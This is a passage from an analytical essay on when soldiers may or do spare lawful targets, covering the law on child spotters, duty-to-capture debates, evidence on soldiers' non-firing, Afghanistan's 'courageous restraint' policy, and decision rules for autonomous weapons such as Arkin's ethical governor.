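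Jenks (2013), in *Law as Shield, Law as Sword*, argues that the law does not distinguish "active" from "direct" participation in hostilities. The English text of the Geneva Conventions uses "active" where the later protocols use "direct", but the equally authentic French texts use *participent directement* throughout. If the two words mean the same, every activity the court added to the crime of using children in hostilities is also one for which an enemy may shoot a child. A boy who carries food to the front line would then be both a victim of Lubanga's crime and a lawful target. Jenks expects the harm mainly in other trials, when a defendant accused of killing civilians argues that they had been helping the enemy in some minor way. Such a defendant could even cite their deaths as proof that they had been in real danger.

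The pre-trial judges listed scouting among the combat-related activities that count as active participation. Their list matters less in the girl's case, because passing a position to men who are about to attack is also direct participation under the ICRC's narrower tests. If she had only been gathering general information for the village, the ICRC's tests would protect her, but the Lubanga judgment, if read as Jenks fears, might not.

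### Whether they had to catch her instead

Provost also argues that soldiers must use the least injurious means available against a child, even one whose conduct left no doubt. He draws this from the ban on superfluous injury, whose original French wording, *maux superflus*, can also mean unnecessary evils. Under this rule, troops may shoot a boy who runs at them firing a Kalashnikov, because nothing else is likely to stop him. A drone crew that finds a uniformed child napping against a tree would have to show what the army gained by killing the child and why less harmful means would not have worked.

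Some lawyers claim almost as much for adults. In Section IX of its guidance, the ICRC says that the force soldiers use against any lawful target "must not exceed what is actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. It derives this limit from military necessity and humanity, the two principles it says underlie all the detailed rules. It does not require soldiers to take extra risks to capture an enemy alive, and it expects the limit to make little difference in large battles. The limit matters most where an army controls the ground and is hunting individuals, much as police do. In an earlier case about targeted killing, Israel's High Court of Justice similarly held that a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities may not be attacked if less harmful means will do, though it accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous to the soldiers.

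In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, the American law professor Ryan Goodman (2013) reaches much the same conclusion on different grounds. He relies on treaty rules, chiefly the ban on superfluous injury in Additional Protocol I, and limits himself to killings that are manifestly unnecessary. In one of his examples, a special forces unit surprises an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him in the back of the head, though they could easily seize him. In another, an enemy soldier is trapped at the bottom of a well with a handgun and no rope, and a platoon that is in no hurry drops three grenades on him. Goodman thinks both killings are unlawful, though not necessarily criminal.

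Colonel W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer, subtitled his attack on Section IX "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a tribute from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes how much he shaped current thinking on the subject, and Goodman concedes that most later criticism of Section IX relies on Parks. The critics say that the idea came from one man, the ICRC's Jean Pictet, that governments rejected it in the 1970s, and that it was then dormant for almost forty years. Goodman replies that they have overlooked a good deal of evidence from the negotiations. Schmitt (2013) answered Goodman in the same journal issue, in *Wound, capture, or kill*. According to Birhane's summary, Schmitt holds that commanders usually prefer capture for practical and political reasons, but that no existing rule obliges them to capture. By Schmitt's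 count in an earlier critique, about forty experts took part in the ICRC's project, and several of them complained that the material in Section IX had reached them late and as a surprise.

The two sides disagree less about extreme cases than their language suggests. According to the ICRC, nobody at its meetings claimed that soldiers must accept more risk to save an enemy's life, or that they may kill him when there is manifestly no military need to. The ICRC is describing its own opponents, so its account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the two sides disagree mostly about who decides what is needed, and whether a commander who gets it wrong has broken a rule or only shown poor judgement.

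The ICRC illustrates Section IX with a case similar to the girl's. An unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and uses a radio or mobile phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him at no extra risk, in which case they should not kill him.

The Rangers did not firmly control any ground. To catch the girl, one of them would have had to leave cover and cross open ground near a village that knew they were there. They would then have had to hold a frightened child whose family might come looking for her. But Rangers could easily have overpowered a small child, and they had already lost their concealment. They later considered catching the next visitor, whoever it was, so they can hardly have thought it too dangerous to catch a girl of five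 or six.

Shooting her also seems to have offered the team no advantage. Killing her could not have undone a report she had already made, and if she had not yet reported their position, taking her radio would have stopped her just as well. So even if the team knew all the facts, the shot was probably unlawful on the ICRC's reading, and on Goodman's if he would extend it from soldiers to a civilian spotter.

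The answers vary with what the team knew and what it could safely do:

| Reading of the law | They understood the radio only after she had left | They were sure in time and could safely catch her | They were sure in time, but catching her meant more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct alone decides, with no duty to capture | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| No killing that is manifestly unnecessary | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
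| Special rules for children | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful only if the need is clear |

If the shot would have been unlawful, the Rangers had no right to fire that they could give up, so their restraint was not mercy in the sense that matters here, however kind their motives. Scharre's story is an example of a spared lawful target only if the team understood in time what the radio meant, and either Parks and Schmitt are right about capture or catching her would have been dangerous. That is possible, but much less certain than the usual telling implies. Lussu's Austrian officer is a safer example, since he was a combatant behind his own lines and Lussu could not have captured him.

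### From permission to duty

Even if the shot was lawful, the laws of war did not require anyone to take it. They withhold protection from certain people, but the ICRC says this does not create even "a legal entitlement to kill such persons without further considerations", let alone an instruction to do so. The treaties do give members of armed forces a right to take part in hostilities, but that right serves to shield them from prosecution for ordinary acts of war. A soldier who spared every lawful target throughout a war would not have broken any of these rules.

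He might well have broken his own country's law. Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, punishes misbehaviour before the enemy with a maximum penalty of death. Most of its nine clauses cover acts such as running away, throwing down one's weapons, cowardice and looting. The eighth covers anyone who "willfully fails to do his utmost to encounter, engage, capture, or destroy" enemy troops, combatants, ships, aircraft or anything else he has a duty to engage.

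In 1757 a British court martial convicted Admiral John Byng under a naval article with very similar wording. It found that he had failed to do his utmost against a French fleet off Minorca. The court cleared him of cowardice, but the article required a death sentence, and marines shot him.

To win a conviction under the eighth clause, a prosecutor must prove that the accused was in the presence of the enemy, that he had a duty to engage a particular enemy, and that he deliberately did less than his utmost. The clause does not itself create that duty, which has to come from an order or from the task in hand. The official commentary gives the example of a soldier who refuses a lawful order to go out on a combat patrol.

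A sniper might have orders to shoot any enemy officer he sees, but lower his rifle after watching one light a cigarette. He could be guilty under the clause, which makes no exception for pity, because he knew his duty and chose not to do it.

The Rangers were much safer from prosecution. They had climbed the mountain to watch for fighters, and none of Scharre's accounts mentions an order to shoot spotters. The distinction between combatants and civilians matters here too, because a prosecutor would have had to argue that a little girl was enemy troops or "any other thing". The clause on endangering one's unit through disobedience, neglect or intentional misconduct seems to offer a stronger case, since her report might have brought an attack. But the Rangers had disobeyed nobody, and it would be strange to call their restraint neglect when the law may well have forbidden the killing.

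Other countries place the duty on different people. In Britain, under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a soldier near the enemy commits an offence if he fails to use his "utmost exertions" to carry out his superiors' lawful commands, and he can go to prison for life. A British sniper who has not been ordered to shoot therefore has more freedom to hold fire than one who has. Canada's National Defence Act has a similar offence for people who have received orders. Under a separate offence, an officer in command must use his utmost exertion to bring his people into action when he meets an enemy he has a duty to engage.

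An order to shoot the girl would have put a Ranger in a far worse position than having no order did. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and military courts infer that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who refuses an order does so at his own risk. Lawyers have disagreed about Section IX since 2009, and he would have had a few seconds to decide whether the order was lawful. Most people would think an order to shoot a five-year-old patently illegal, and a court martial might agree. But a prosecutor might argue that her age was irrelevant to whether she was a target, as the Pentagon's manual now states.

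### Who has the discretion

The freedom to spare a lawful target belongs first to the state, whose rules of engagement can forbid shots that the law allows. If Parks and Schmitt are right about capture, a state could also order its troops to shoot every lawful target they meet, as long as they still accepted surrenders and respected the limits on harm to civilians.

Commanders have whatever freedom the government leaves them. They can order a soldier to take a lawful shot, and he risks a court martial if he then spares the target. The US standing rules of engagement give a unit's commander both the right and the obligation to defend it. This is probably the closest anyone came to having a duty to act against the girl's radio, but it was a duty to protect the team, which didn't require killing her. The team leader could have met it by moving his men, seizing the radio or preparing for a fight.

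Soldiers decide what rules and orders leave open. On the mountaintop that was much, because no rule or order that Scharre mentions covered a child with a radio. The choice fell to the few men there, who by his account never noticed that they had a choice.

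## How often do soldiers hold fire, and why?

### The ratio of fire

The best-known figure on soldiers who don't shoot comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a Detroit newspaperman who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War. In his 1947 book *Men Against Fire*, he told commanders to expect no more than a quarter of their infantrymen to use their weapons in a fight, and he put the average nearer 15 per cent. He gave several reasons, including the inertia that comes with fear, but the best remembered is moral. He thought Americans learned so early that killing was wrong that the lesson kept them from firing, even though they were hardly aware of it. If he was right, Lussu and Orwell were unusual only because they wrote about sparing the enemy, which most infantrymen do most of the time.

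Marshall said he got the figure by gathering the survivors of a rifle company soon after a battle and questioning them together, spending two days or more on each day of fighting. Leading historians repeated the figure and the army accepted it. He later estimated that 55 per cent of soldiers fired in Korea and nearly all did in Vietnam, and his supporters credited the increase to better training.

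In 1988 Roger Spiller, who taught history at the US Army's staff college, argued that Marshall had never collected the data. Fredric Smoler's article in American Heritage (1989) sets out the case. Marshall claimed at different times to have interviewed about 400 companies, 603, and "something over 500". At his stated pace, even 400 would have taken him until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. His assistant John Westover, who was usually present, could not remember him ever asking who had fired. Spiller found no calculations in Marshall's surviving notebooks and no mention of such statistics in his letters.

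Marshall did interview the men who fought on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, but the problem there was too much shooting. The official history, which two colleagues edited from his manuscript, describes an engineer running along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Men fired wildly at bushes and kept firing after the engineer admitted that he had seen nobody. Drawing on Marshall's memoirs, the military historian Robert Engen (2011) reports in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that Marshall chose not to report the wild firing at the time because he had already decided that too little fire was the real problem.

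One witness did hear Marshall ask about firing. In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), John Whiteclay Chambers recounts what he heard from Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan said Marshall sat in a bunker with half a dozen tired men for an hour or two, asked where they had been and what they had seen, and took a few notes. Marshall asked who had fired only in passing and did not press the question. Chambers concludes that the famous ratio was probably a guess. Brennan's account fits Westover's, but he was recalling two or three visits from half a century earlier, in a different war, so it can't settle what Marshall did in Europe.

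None of this shows what the true American figure was. For comparison, Engen turned to the Canadian army, which fought the same enemy in the same theatres with similar equipment. He read more than 150 long questionnaires about tactics, filled in by Canadian infantry officers fresh from combat in 1944 and 1945. Officers who commented on the amount of rifle fire usually complained that there was too much, because it wasted ammunition and gave away positions. A few mentioned men who took little part in the fighting, mostly exhausted soldiers or raw replacements. None described anything like three-quarters of a company sitting out the battle.

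Specialist British and Canadian teams also studied how infantrymen used their weapons in more than 100 rifle companies between the Normandy landings and May 1945. They talked to privates as well as officers, and they do not seem to have noticed widespread non-firing either. Engen admits that their silence is not positive evidence. Still, they were doing roughly the job Marshall said he had done, and it is hard to see how they could have missed such a pattern.

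### Why a silent rifle proves little

Even if Marshall's figure of 15 per cent had come from an honest count, it would have covered only one battle for each company. As Engen points out, Marshall never checked whether the men who did not fire in one battle fired in a later one, so he could not know whether the same men always held back or different men did each time. An inborn reluctance to kill would explain the first pattern much better than the second.

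He also could not have told reluctance to kill from the other reasons soldiers hold fire. A rifleman may be frozen with fear, worn out, or anxious not to draw fire onto his own foxhole. On the dispersed battlefields of the Second World War, riflemen often had nobody to shoot at. In quiet sectors the two sides sometimes kept an informal truce, and self-preservation explained these truces as much as reluctance to kill did.

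He may also have been doing what his trainers taught him. A Canadian instructors' manual of 1944 cited an estimate that armies in the previous war had fired 75,000 rounds for every casualty, and told officers to care about accuracy rather than volume. A training memorandum from the same year told the soldier to wait, and then wait again, even if he was "frantically excited". In a well-drilled platoon that let the Germans come within fifty yards, many soldiers would have held their fire for most of the morning for reasons unrelated to mercy.

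In 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 Vietnam veterans of the US 1st Cavalry Division to try to separate these causes, and he summarises the results in an article on HistoryNet. Only nine said they had never fired at the enemy. Because veterans might not admit to that, Glenn also asked about their comrades. The veterans estimated that in any given engagement, about 84 per cent of soldiers with rifles and other individual weapons fired, as did about 90 per cent of those with machine guns and similar weapons.

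Roughly one rifleman in six did not fire. When the veterans explained why a fellow soldier hadn't fired, 80 per cent gave fear as one of the causes, though they said it usually passed, sometimes within the same fight. Some soldiers had other jobs, such as calling in artillery, treating the wounded or carrying ammunition. A man at the back of a column in thick jungle could hear a fight ahead and be unable to fire without hitting his friends. Some rifles jammed. Reconnaissance patrols let enemy soldiers walk past because a shot would have ended the patrol, and ambush parties did the same when an enemy column turned out to be far too big for them.

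Moral conviction appears in Glenn's account mostly in the form of conscientious objectors serving as medics or ammunition bearers. One veteran remembered a medic who told his platoon that he would not fire even if the enemy were overrunning it, and said that the men respected him. A medic like that has ruled out killing anybody, whereas Trevelyan was willing to kill Germans and let one go. Glenn reports nothing like Trevelyan's case, but he says his list of reasons is incomplete, and he was relying on what men remembered, some two decades later, about other men's motives.

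A soldier who fires has not necessarily tried to kill anyone, either. He may aim high, or fire at a hedge to make the enemy take cover, and Marshall or Glenn would still have counted him as having fired. Tens of thousands of rounds were fired for each man hit, so many misses could have been deliberate, and officers had no way to spot them.

A more basic problem is that these ratios describe firefights, in which the enemy is shooting back. Walzer's soldiers were looking at men who didn't know anyone was there. Even from a perfect count of who fired at Geilenkirchen or in the Ia Drang valley, we could infer little about what a sniper does when the man in his scope stops to light a cigarette.

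No source gives a rate for how often soldiers spare lawful targets out of mercy, for any army or any war. Calculating one would require counting the occasions when a soldier had a lawful target in his sights, knew the target was lawful, was free to fire and had no tactical reason to wait, and then counting how often he let the target go out of concern for that person. Orwell's remark that this sort of thing happens all the time may be true, or such mercy may be rare.

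### Attitudes, training and the people next to you

Researchers have found it easier to ask soldiers what they think. In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team collected anonymous questionnaires from about 1,300 soldiers and 450 Marines in Iraq. The survey ran from 28 August to 3 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Earlier teams had asked about stress, morale and suicide, but commanders in Iraq now wanted questions about ethics as well, to improve training.

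*Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Sara Wood, 2007), an article from the Pentagon's own press service, reported that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half said they would report a member of their team for unethical behaviour. One in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property needlessly, which covered stealing from people, breaking their belongings, and hitting or kicking them.

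Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that these troops had seen friends killed and were angry, but that good leadership had kept them from acting on their thoughts. She may have been right about torture. As a general claim, though, this conflicts with the reports of the one in ten who had just said they did act, and people tend to under-report their own misconduct even when they answer anonymously.

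The survey was about people whom the law already protects, though it is often quoted as a measure of how merciful soldiers are. A Marine who refrains from kicking a shopkeeper is obeying the law, and we can't infer from his answer whether he would shoot a sleeping insurgent. Respect for civilians and reluctance to kill a legal target may go together, but a soldier can also despise the local population and still balk at killing one tired man at close range.

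If most soldiers would keep quiet about a comrade who beat a prisoner, as the answers about reporting suggest, they would probably also keep quiet about one who let an enemy go, because in both cases they are loyal to the team. This is one more reason to expect official records to leave out acts of mercy, even where they were common.

*The Roots of Restraint in War*, published by the ICRC in 2018, is the fullest attempt to explain why fighters observe limits in battle. The organisation worked with six scholars for two years on eight case studies in five countries. The cases covered two state militaries and several kinds of armed group, from tightly run ones to bands embedded in their own communities. Its main explanation for restraint is socialisation, the process by which a group's members come to accept its norms and act on them.

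Soldiers learn some of those norms from manuals and lectures, and others informally from the people they serve with. Which source matters more depends on the kind of group, because a norm that a sergeant can drill into a conscript has to reach a village militia another way. The ICRC found that the law works better when trainers tie it to its underlying values than when they teach it alone. Oxfam's *What restrains extreme violence* singles this out as the study's most important result. A soldier who thinks "it is not who we are" is less likely to look for an exception than one who thinks "it is against the law".

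That second thought resembles Scharre's mountaintop, where nobody had to argue against shooting a child because nobody suggested it. The study therefore offers a plausible mechanism for why soldiers spare legal targets. But it examines why fighters obey limits, not why they sometimes hold fire when those limits would let them shoot, and its case studies explain conduct without measuring how often it occurs. A unit's identity can also discourage restraint, for example if the unit prides itself on never letting an enemy escape.

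When the ICRC released the study, it said that formal legal instruction still makes a real difference, despite the emphasis on values. In *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog, a researcher who surveyed US Army personnel argues that training in the laws of war changes attitudes and behaviour and produces more restraint in operations. The researcher concedes that hardly anyone had tested this systematically, although humanitarian organisations and governments train hundreds of thousands of fighters every year.

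*Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* compares cadets at West Point, student officers at civilian universities and serving American soldiers. Training can shift what they say they would prefer to do in battle, though not all the results were encouraging. Respondents tended to think that protecting civilians meant losing military advantage or putting their own side in danger. In Afghanistan in 2009, the general in command asked his troops to accept more of these disadvantages to protect civilians.

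### "Courageous restraint"

General Stanley McChrystal, who had spent years running the units that hunted terrorist leaders in Iraq, took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan in 2009. The war was going badly, and civilian deaths were turning Afghans against the foreigners. On 2 July that year, he issued a tactical directive, most of it classified, telling commanders to limit air strikes and other heavy fire against houses and anywhere else civilians were likely to die. He acknowledged that this "entails risk to our troops", but argued that an alienated population was more dangerous.

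The policy became known as courageous restraint. Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro give the most detailed account in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017). Felter had led the team that explained McChrystal's intentions to the troops, so he is well informed but not quite neutral.

Their model case is a battalion of US Marines in Garmsir, in the southern province of Helmand. In January 2010 a crowd surrounded the Marines after the Taliban planted a rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. People threw rocks and bricks, and several Marines suffered concussion. Their rules would have let the Marines use more force, but they didn't, and the crowd eventually went home. In the following months the battalion was among the best in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told it where they were. The Marines' restraint may not explain this success,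 since a battalion that disciplined may have been good at other things too.

The U.S. Naval Institute reported that in mid-April that year Nick Carter, the British general commanding in the south, suggested a medal for this sort of conduct, and that McChrystal's staff looked at how it might work. McChrystal thought the army should recognise such courage, but National Review reported that he didn't want a new medal for it, and the proposal was never adopted.

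Many troops disliked the policy. An American officer described a raid in which fire from a thick-walled compound badly wounded a Ranger. The platoon tried grenades, machine guns and rockets, and asked a helicopter overhead to fire a missile, but was ordered to withdraw instead. A British sergeant in Sangin, one of the worst places in Helmand, agreed that too many civilians had died but complained that "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back".

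The directive did not say that, since it left the right of self-defence unchanged. In *No, Really*, Jason Lemieux (2010) took complaints like this as evidence that the troops either did not understand counterinsurgency or would not accept its logic. That is too hard on the sergeant, who accepted much of that logic. Officers between McChrystal and the front line may well have added their own restrictions, since General David Petraeus forbade subordinates to do so when he took over in July 2010. Petraeus also gave equal weight to protecting Afghan civilians and his own troops, but he still asked for much the same patience, using a different term for it.

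Soldiers may have complied with the policy for reasons other than pity. One Ranger commander said his unit feared an incident that would get it into trouble with headquarters and shut down its operations. General McChrystal thought the troops who understood the policy were those who had lived near Afghans for some time. This is only his impression, though it fits what the ICRC found about values.

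In the year after the directive, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and civilian deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Felter and Shapiro also allow for the amount of fighting. McChrystal's force had been killing or wounding about 0.04 civilians per combat incident, or one for every 25 incidents, and that rate halved to 0.02. The insurgents' rate stayed at around 0.15 throughout.

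It's less clear how much of this decline the directive caused. Felter and Shapiro date its start to late May 2009, about five weeks before McChrystal signed the directive. They reasonably credit the new emphasis from the top, but that would mean the written rule was only part of the cause. The number of combat incidents also rose all summer. If many of the extra incidents were brief exchanges of rifle fire in empty fields, civilian casualties per incident would have fallen even if nobody had become more careful.

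Total civilian deaths rose that year, because the Taliban caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro think the restrictions probably contributed, since fighters whom NATO did not bomb remained free to lay mines and attack again. This is the closest the statistics come to showing the danger that Trevelyan's sergeant warned about. Nobody has worked out how many of the deaths to attribute to the restrictions.

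The evidence is better for the effect on later attacks. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces killed civilians led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks. It also led to about 1.6 fewer tips from the public in the province over the following week. In Afghanistan, the advisory team led by Felter found in April 2010 that attacks on foreign troops stayed higher for fourteen weeks after those troops killed civilians. Civilian deaths caused by the Taliban also raised violence, but by much less. McChrystal said the finding "really affected" him.

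The complaints were about soldiers dying, but Felter and Shapiro don't estimate how many more or fewer died because of the policy. American deaths in Afghanistan rose steeply between 2009 and 2010, but so did the number of Americans there and the intensity of the fighting, so the raw totals don't show the policy's effect. The research on later attacks suggests that restraint protects troops over a period of weeks, but it doesn't address immediate danger like that faced by the Ranger who needed the missile that afternoon.

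All of these numbers concern harm to bystanders. A pilot who doesn't bomb a compound because a family lives there also spares the gunman on the roof, often giving up a lawful shot, but he does it for the family or because a general told him to. These studies of civilian casualties can't show whether sparing an enemy fighter for his own sake brings any military benefit. The Marines' tips came from villagers, and insurgents seem unlikely to offer tips out of gratitude for being spared.

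### A change of mood in Washington

Petraeus and McChrystal disagreed about details, but both treated restraint as a way to win. The Pentagon's present leaders treat it mostly as an obstacle. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. That September he told several hundred generals and admirals at Quantico, in Virginia, that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". He used the phrase again in March 2026, at the start of the American campaign against Iran.

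Outsiders can't tell from speeches how far practice has moved, because speeches don't set the rules of engagement and those rules are mostly secret. Looser rules would not change what the law forbids, but they would leave more shots to a soldier's choice, so more of whatever restraint survives would have to come from soldiers themselves. Those soldiers would be serving under leaders who had told them that restraint lost the last war. If the ICRC is right about how soldiers acquire their norms, that message matters as much as the text of the rules.

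### What distance does

People often assume that it's easier to kill from far away, and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s give this some support. About 65 per cent of his subjects followed an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger in another room what they believed was a lethal electric shock. When they had to hold the victim's hand down on the shock plate, 30 per cent still obeyed. But Milgram's victims were innocent volunteers, not enemy soldiers.

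Glenn's Vietnam survey offers weak evidence of the same thing. Nearly 80 per cent of the veterans had fired at the enemy on 50 occasions or fewer, while a third of the helicopter crews had done so more than 100 times. But the crews flew from one fight to another, so they had more chances to fire, and a door gunner at treetop height was not very far from the enemy.

Drone crews work thousands of miles from their targets but usually see them in more detail than a rifleman does. Most research on these crews is about how the work affects them. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft, and found similar rates of mental-health diagnoses after adjusting for differences such as age and length of service. A year later Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that about 4 per cent of more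 than a thousand drone operators had serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Killing from a distance therefore still seems to trouble at least some of them.

Neither study measured restraint. A pilot can lose sleep over a strike that he would carry out again, and one who let a man go might sleep well and never see a doctor. Havinskyi, the Ukrainian pilot, was evidently affected by what his camera could show him, but he was able to keep killing by making it a rule not to look at faces.

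Fear and haste, which help make the older evidence hard to interpret, explain much less of what a distant drone crew does. A crew in Nevada has no reason to fear return fire and may watch a man for hours before anyone decides whether to strike. But it seldom decides alone, because it usually needs clearance from a commander, with lawyers and analysts looking at the same picture. When it doesn't fire, it may be because someone else said no. A pilot flying a small drone from a cellar in Ukraine probably has more freedom to decide. His camera would also record any man he spared, but the footage wouldn't show why.

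## Would a machine that applies the law exactly have fired?

Scharre says of the girl with the goats that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl". That doesn't follow, even if he is right that shooting her would have been lawful.

A sentry on a mountaintop has several options when a child walks past, such as shooting, waiting, calling out, reporting or moving. If the girl is a lawful target, the law permits shooting her, but it also permits waiting. Scharre must also assume that the machine shoots whenever the law permits it to conclude that it would kill her, and no treaty contains such a rule.

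The law permits holding fire in nearly every case. The most likely exceptions come from duties to protect people. For example, the Third Geneva Convention requires an army to protect its prisoners of war from violence, and if a mob attacks a prison camp, the guards may have to fire to protect them. No such duty applied on the mountaintop.

Perhaps Scharre has in mind a machine programmed only with the law. It would lack whatever kept the idea of shooting a small child from occurring to the Rangers. But it would also have no reason to shoot her, because the law of targeting doesn't supply a goal. Someone would have to give the machine a task and a decision rule, and whether it fired would depend on those.

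Scharre describes a similar choice elsewhere in the talk. An enemy jams an armed drone's signals, cutting it off from its operators. The drone could fly home, keep taking pictures, strike preplanned targets, or attack new ones it finds, such as a mobile missile launcher. All four could be lawful, and Scharre says militaries will have to write code that determines which the drone does. They will also have to write code that determines what a machine does when it encounters a child with a radio.

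### Three decision rules

Suppose the army had put a sentry machine on the mountaintop, with a camera, a microphone and a rifle, to watch for Taliban fighters and guard a few soldiers resting below the ridge. Its designers could give it one of three rules. A permissive rule would have it fire at every lawful target. A mission rule would have it fire only if the target is lawful and the mission requires the shot. A threshold rule would add that the shot must be worth more than some set amount.

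The rules need different information about the girl:

| Input | Permissive rule | Mission rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Matters only if the chosen reading of the law gives children extra protection | The same, unless the orders mention children | Helps to set the threshold |
| Radio | Is she sending, and to whom? | Also, do the orders cover people who report positions? | Also, how much does she add to what the enemy knows? |
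| Intent | Is the act designed to help the enemy? | The same | Also, does she understand it, and did someone force her? |
| Threat | Could her report harm the soldiers? | Would it defeat the mission? | How likely is an attack, and how many would die? |
| Alternatives | Matter only if the law requires capture where that is safe | Could the soldiers move, or take the radio? | How well would each alternative work? |

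Under the permissive rule, whether the machine fires depends entirely on the legal finding, which has to be yes or no even though the evidence comes in degrees. Suppose the designers require 90 per cent confidence (all the numbers here are invented). When the girl first appears, the machine has no grounds for an attack. A chirp from her radio might raise its confidence that she is spotting for the enemy to 60 per cent, which is still too low to fire. If she is describing where the soldiers lie, and the machine can pick up her words and translate them, its confidence rises to 97 per cent and it shoots her, so better hearing puts her in more danger.

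The designers also have to choose an interpretation of the law. Under the Pentagon's, the girl's age doesn't affect whether shooting her is lawful. Under the ICRC's, the shot is unlawful if someone could safely capture her, but a rifle on a tripod can't capture anyone. She might therefore be a lawful target for the machine but not for the soldiers it replaced, unless the machine could call them in time.

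So Scharre is right about a machine with the permissive rule, provided the facts are clear and its designers chose a reading of the law that lets it shoot. But morality aside, the rule is a poor one for most military purposes. A machine that fired at the first lawful target it detected would give away its position and ruin any ambush. Glenn's Vietnam veterans remembered reconnaissance patrols letting enemy soldiers walk past for this reason. The rule makes more sense where delay is fatal and the target carries no people, as with the guns that defend ships against missiles.

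Under the mission rule, the machine would probably have spared the girl, because its orders concern fighters crossing the border. But "requires" can mean two things. It can mean that she belongs to a category the orders tell the machine to attack. If "enemy scouts" is on the list, the machine shoots her as soon as it identifies her as one with high confidence. It can also mean that the mission will fail unless the machine shoots. The machine would then have to predict whether the fighters already knew about the soldiers, and whether a shot would bring the whole village out, as the gunfight later did.

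A list is easy to program, but it includes people its author never had in mind. A machine in Lussu's place with "officers" on its list would have killed the Austrian whether or not he had lit a cigarette. Prediction fits particular cases better but is much harder. Even the Rangers could not have said that morning whether the girl's report would bring an attack.

The threshold rule needs a number for the benefit of the shot. One simple version is

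B = (p − q) × n

where p is the chance of an attack on the soldiers if the machine takes the best course short of killing her, q is the chance if it shoots her, and n is the number of soldiers whom such an attack would kill on average. The machine fires only if B is greater than a threshold T.

Suppose p is 30 per cent, q is 10 per cent and n is one. Then B is 0.2, a fifth of a soldier's life. The machine shoots the girl if T is 0.1, but not if its designers have set T at 0.5 for small children. But someone else in the village might have told the fighters anyway. If shooting her would therefore cut the risk only from 30 per cent to 28, B falls to 0.02 and the machine holds fire at either threshold. If a soldier could run out and take the radio, p would be about as low as q, and shooting her would have almost no benefit.

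The answer therefore depends on estimates that nobody on the mountaintop could have made with any confidence. Here, the benefit changes tenfold depending on what other people in the village might do. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot that weighed its actions using similar scores, and warns that even a typing error in the code could reverse its priorities. The threshold, T, is also hard to choose. If T is 0.5, the machine may kill a five-year-old when doing so saves more than half a soldier's life on average. Few ministers would want to approve that rule, but any other value of T would commit them to a similar one.

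### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had to choose a decision rule when he designed the best-known system for keeping an armed robot within the law. The US Army Research Office funded the system, and Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. They call its central part an "ethical governor", after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

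The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. In the team's simulations, the control software proposed to fire at every enemy target it identified. The control software therefore already followed the permissive rule, and the governor's task was to block shots.

It begins by turning sensor data into simple statements, for example that the target is an enemy unit, that it is inside a zone where the mission allows attacks, or that it is near a hospital. If the identification isn't certain enough, the robot holds fire and can move for a better look. The robot then checks the shot against prohibitions that programmers derive from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and it doesn't fire if the shot would break any of them. If the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

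Under the permissive rule, the robot would fire on a target that passed these checks. The governor instead requires an obligation, meaning an instruction in this mission's rules of engagement to attack targets of this kind. If there is none, the robot carries on with its mission without firing. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, grant that permission might conceivably be enough, but decide that "Permissibility alone is inadequate", partly because an explicit instruction makes it easier to say who is responsible for a death.

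This design for a law-abiding robot uses the mission rule, written as a list. The robot would not have fired on the girl unless someone had written an order that covered child scouts.

If there is an obligation, the governor searches through weapons, aiming patterns and release points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anything else. It blocks the shot if even the best combination does too much harm for the target's military importance. In the prototype, a table matching five levels of importance with four levels of collateral damage determined how much harm was too much. One simulation put an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The program found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that kept both buildings safe, and allowed the strike even though the people in the taxi might die.

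Nallur doubts that any known governor could make the judgement that proportionality requires. The table avoids this difficulty because the people who filled it in had already made the judgement, using values they described as purely hypothetical. The proportionality check is a little like the threshold rule, but it weighs only harm to bystanders and their property. It ignores the target's own life, so it would give the singing signaller on the road no more weight than an empty truck.

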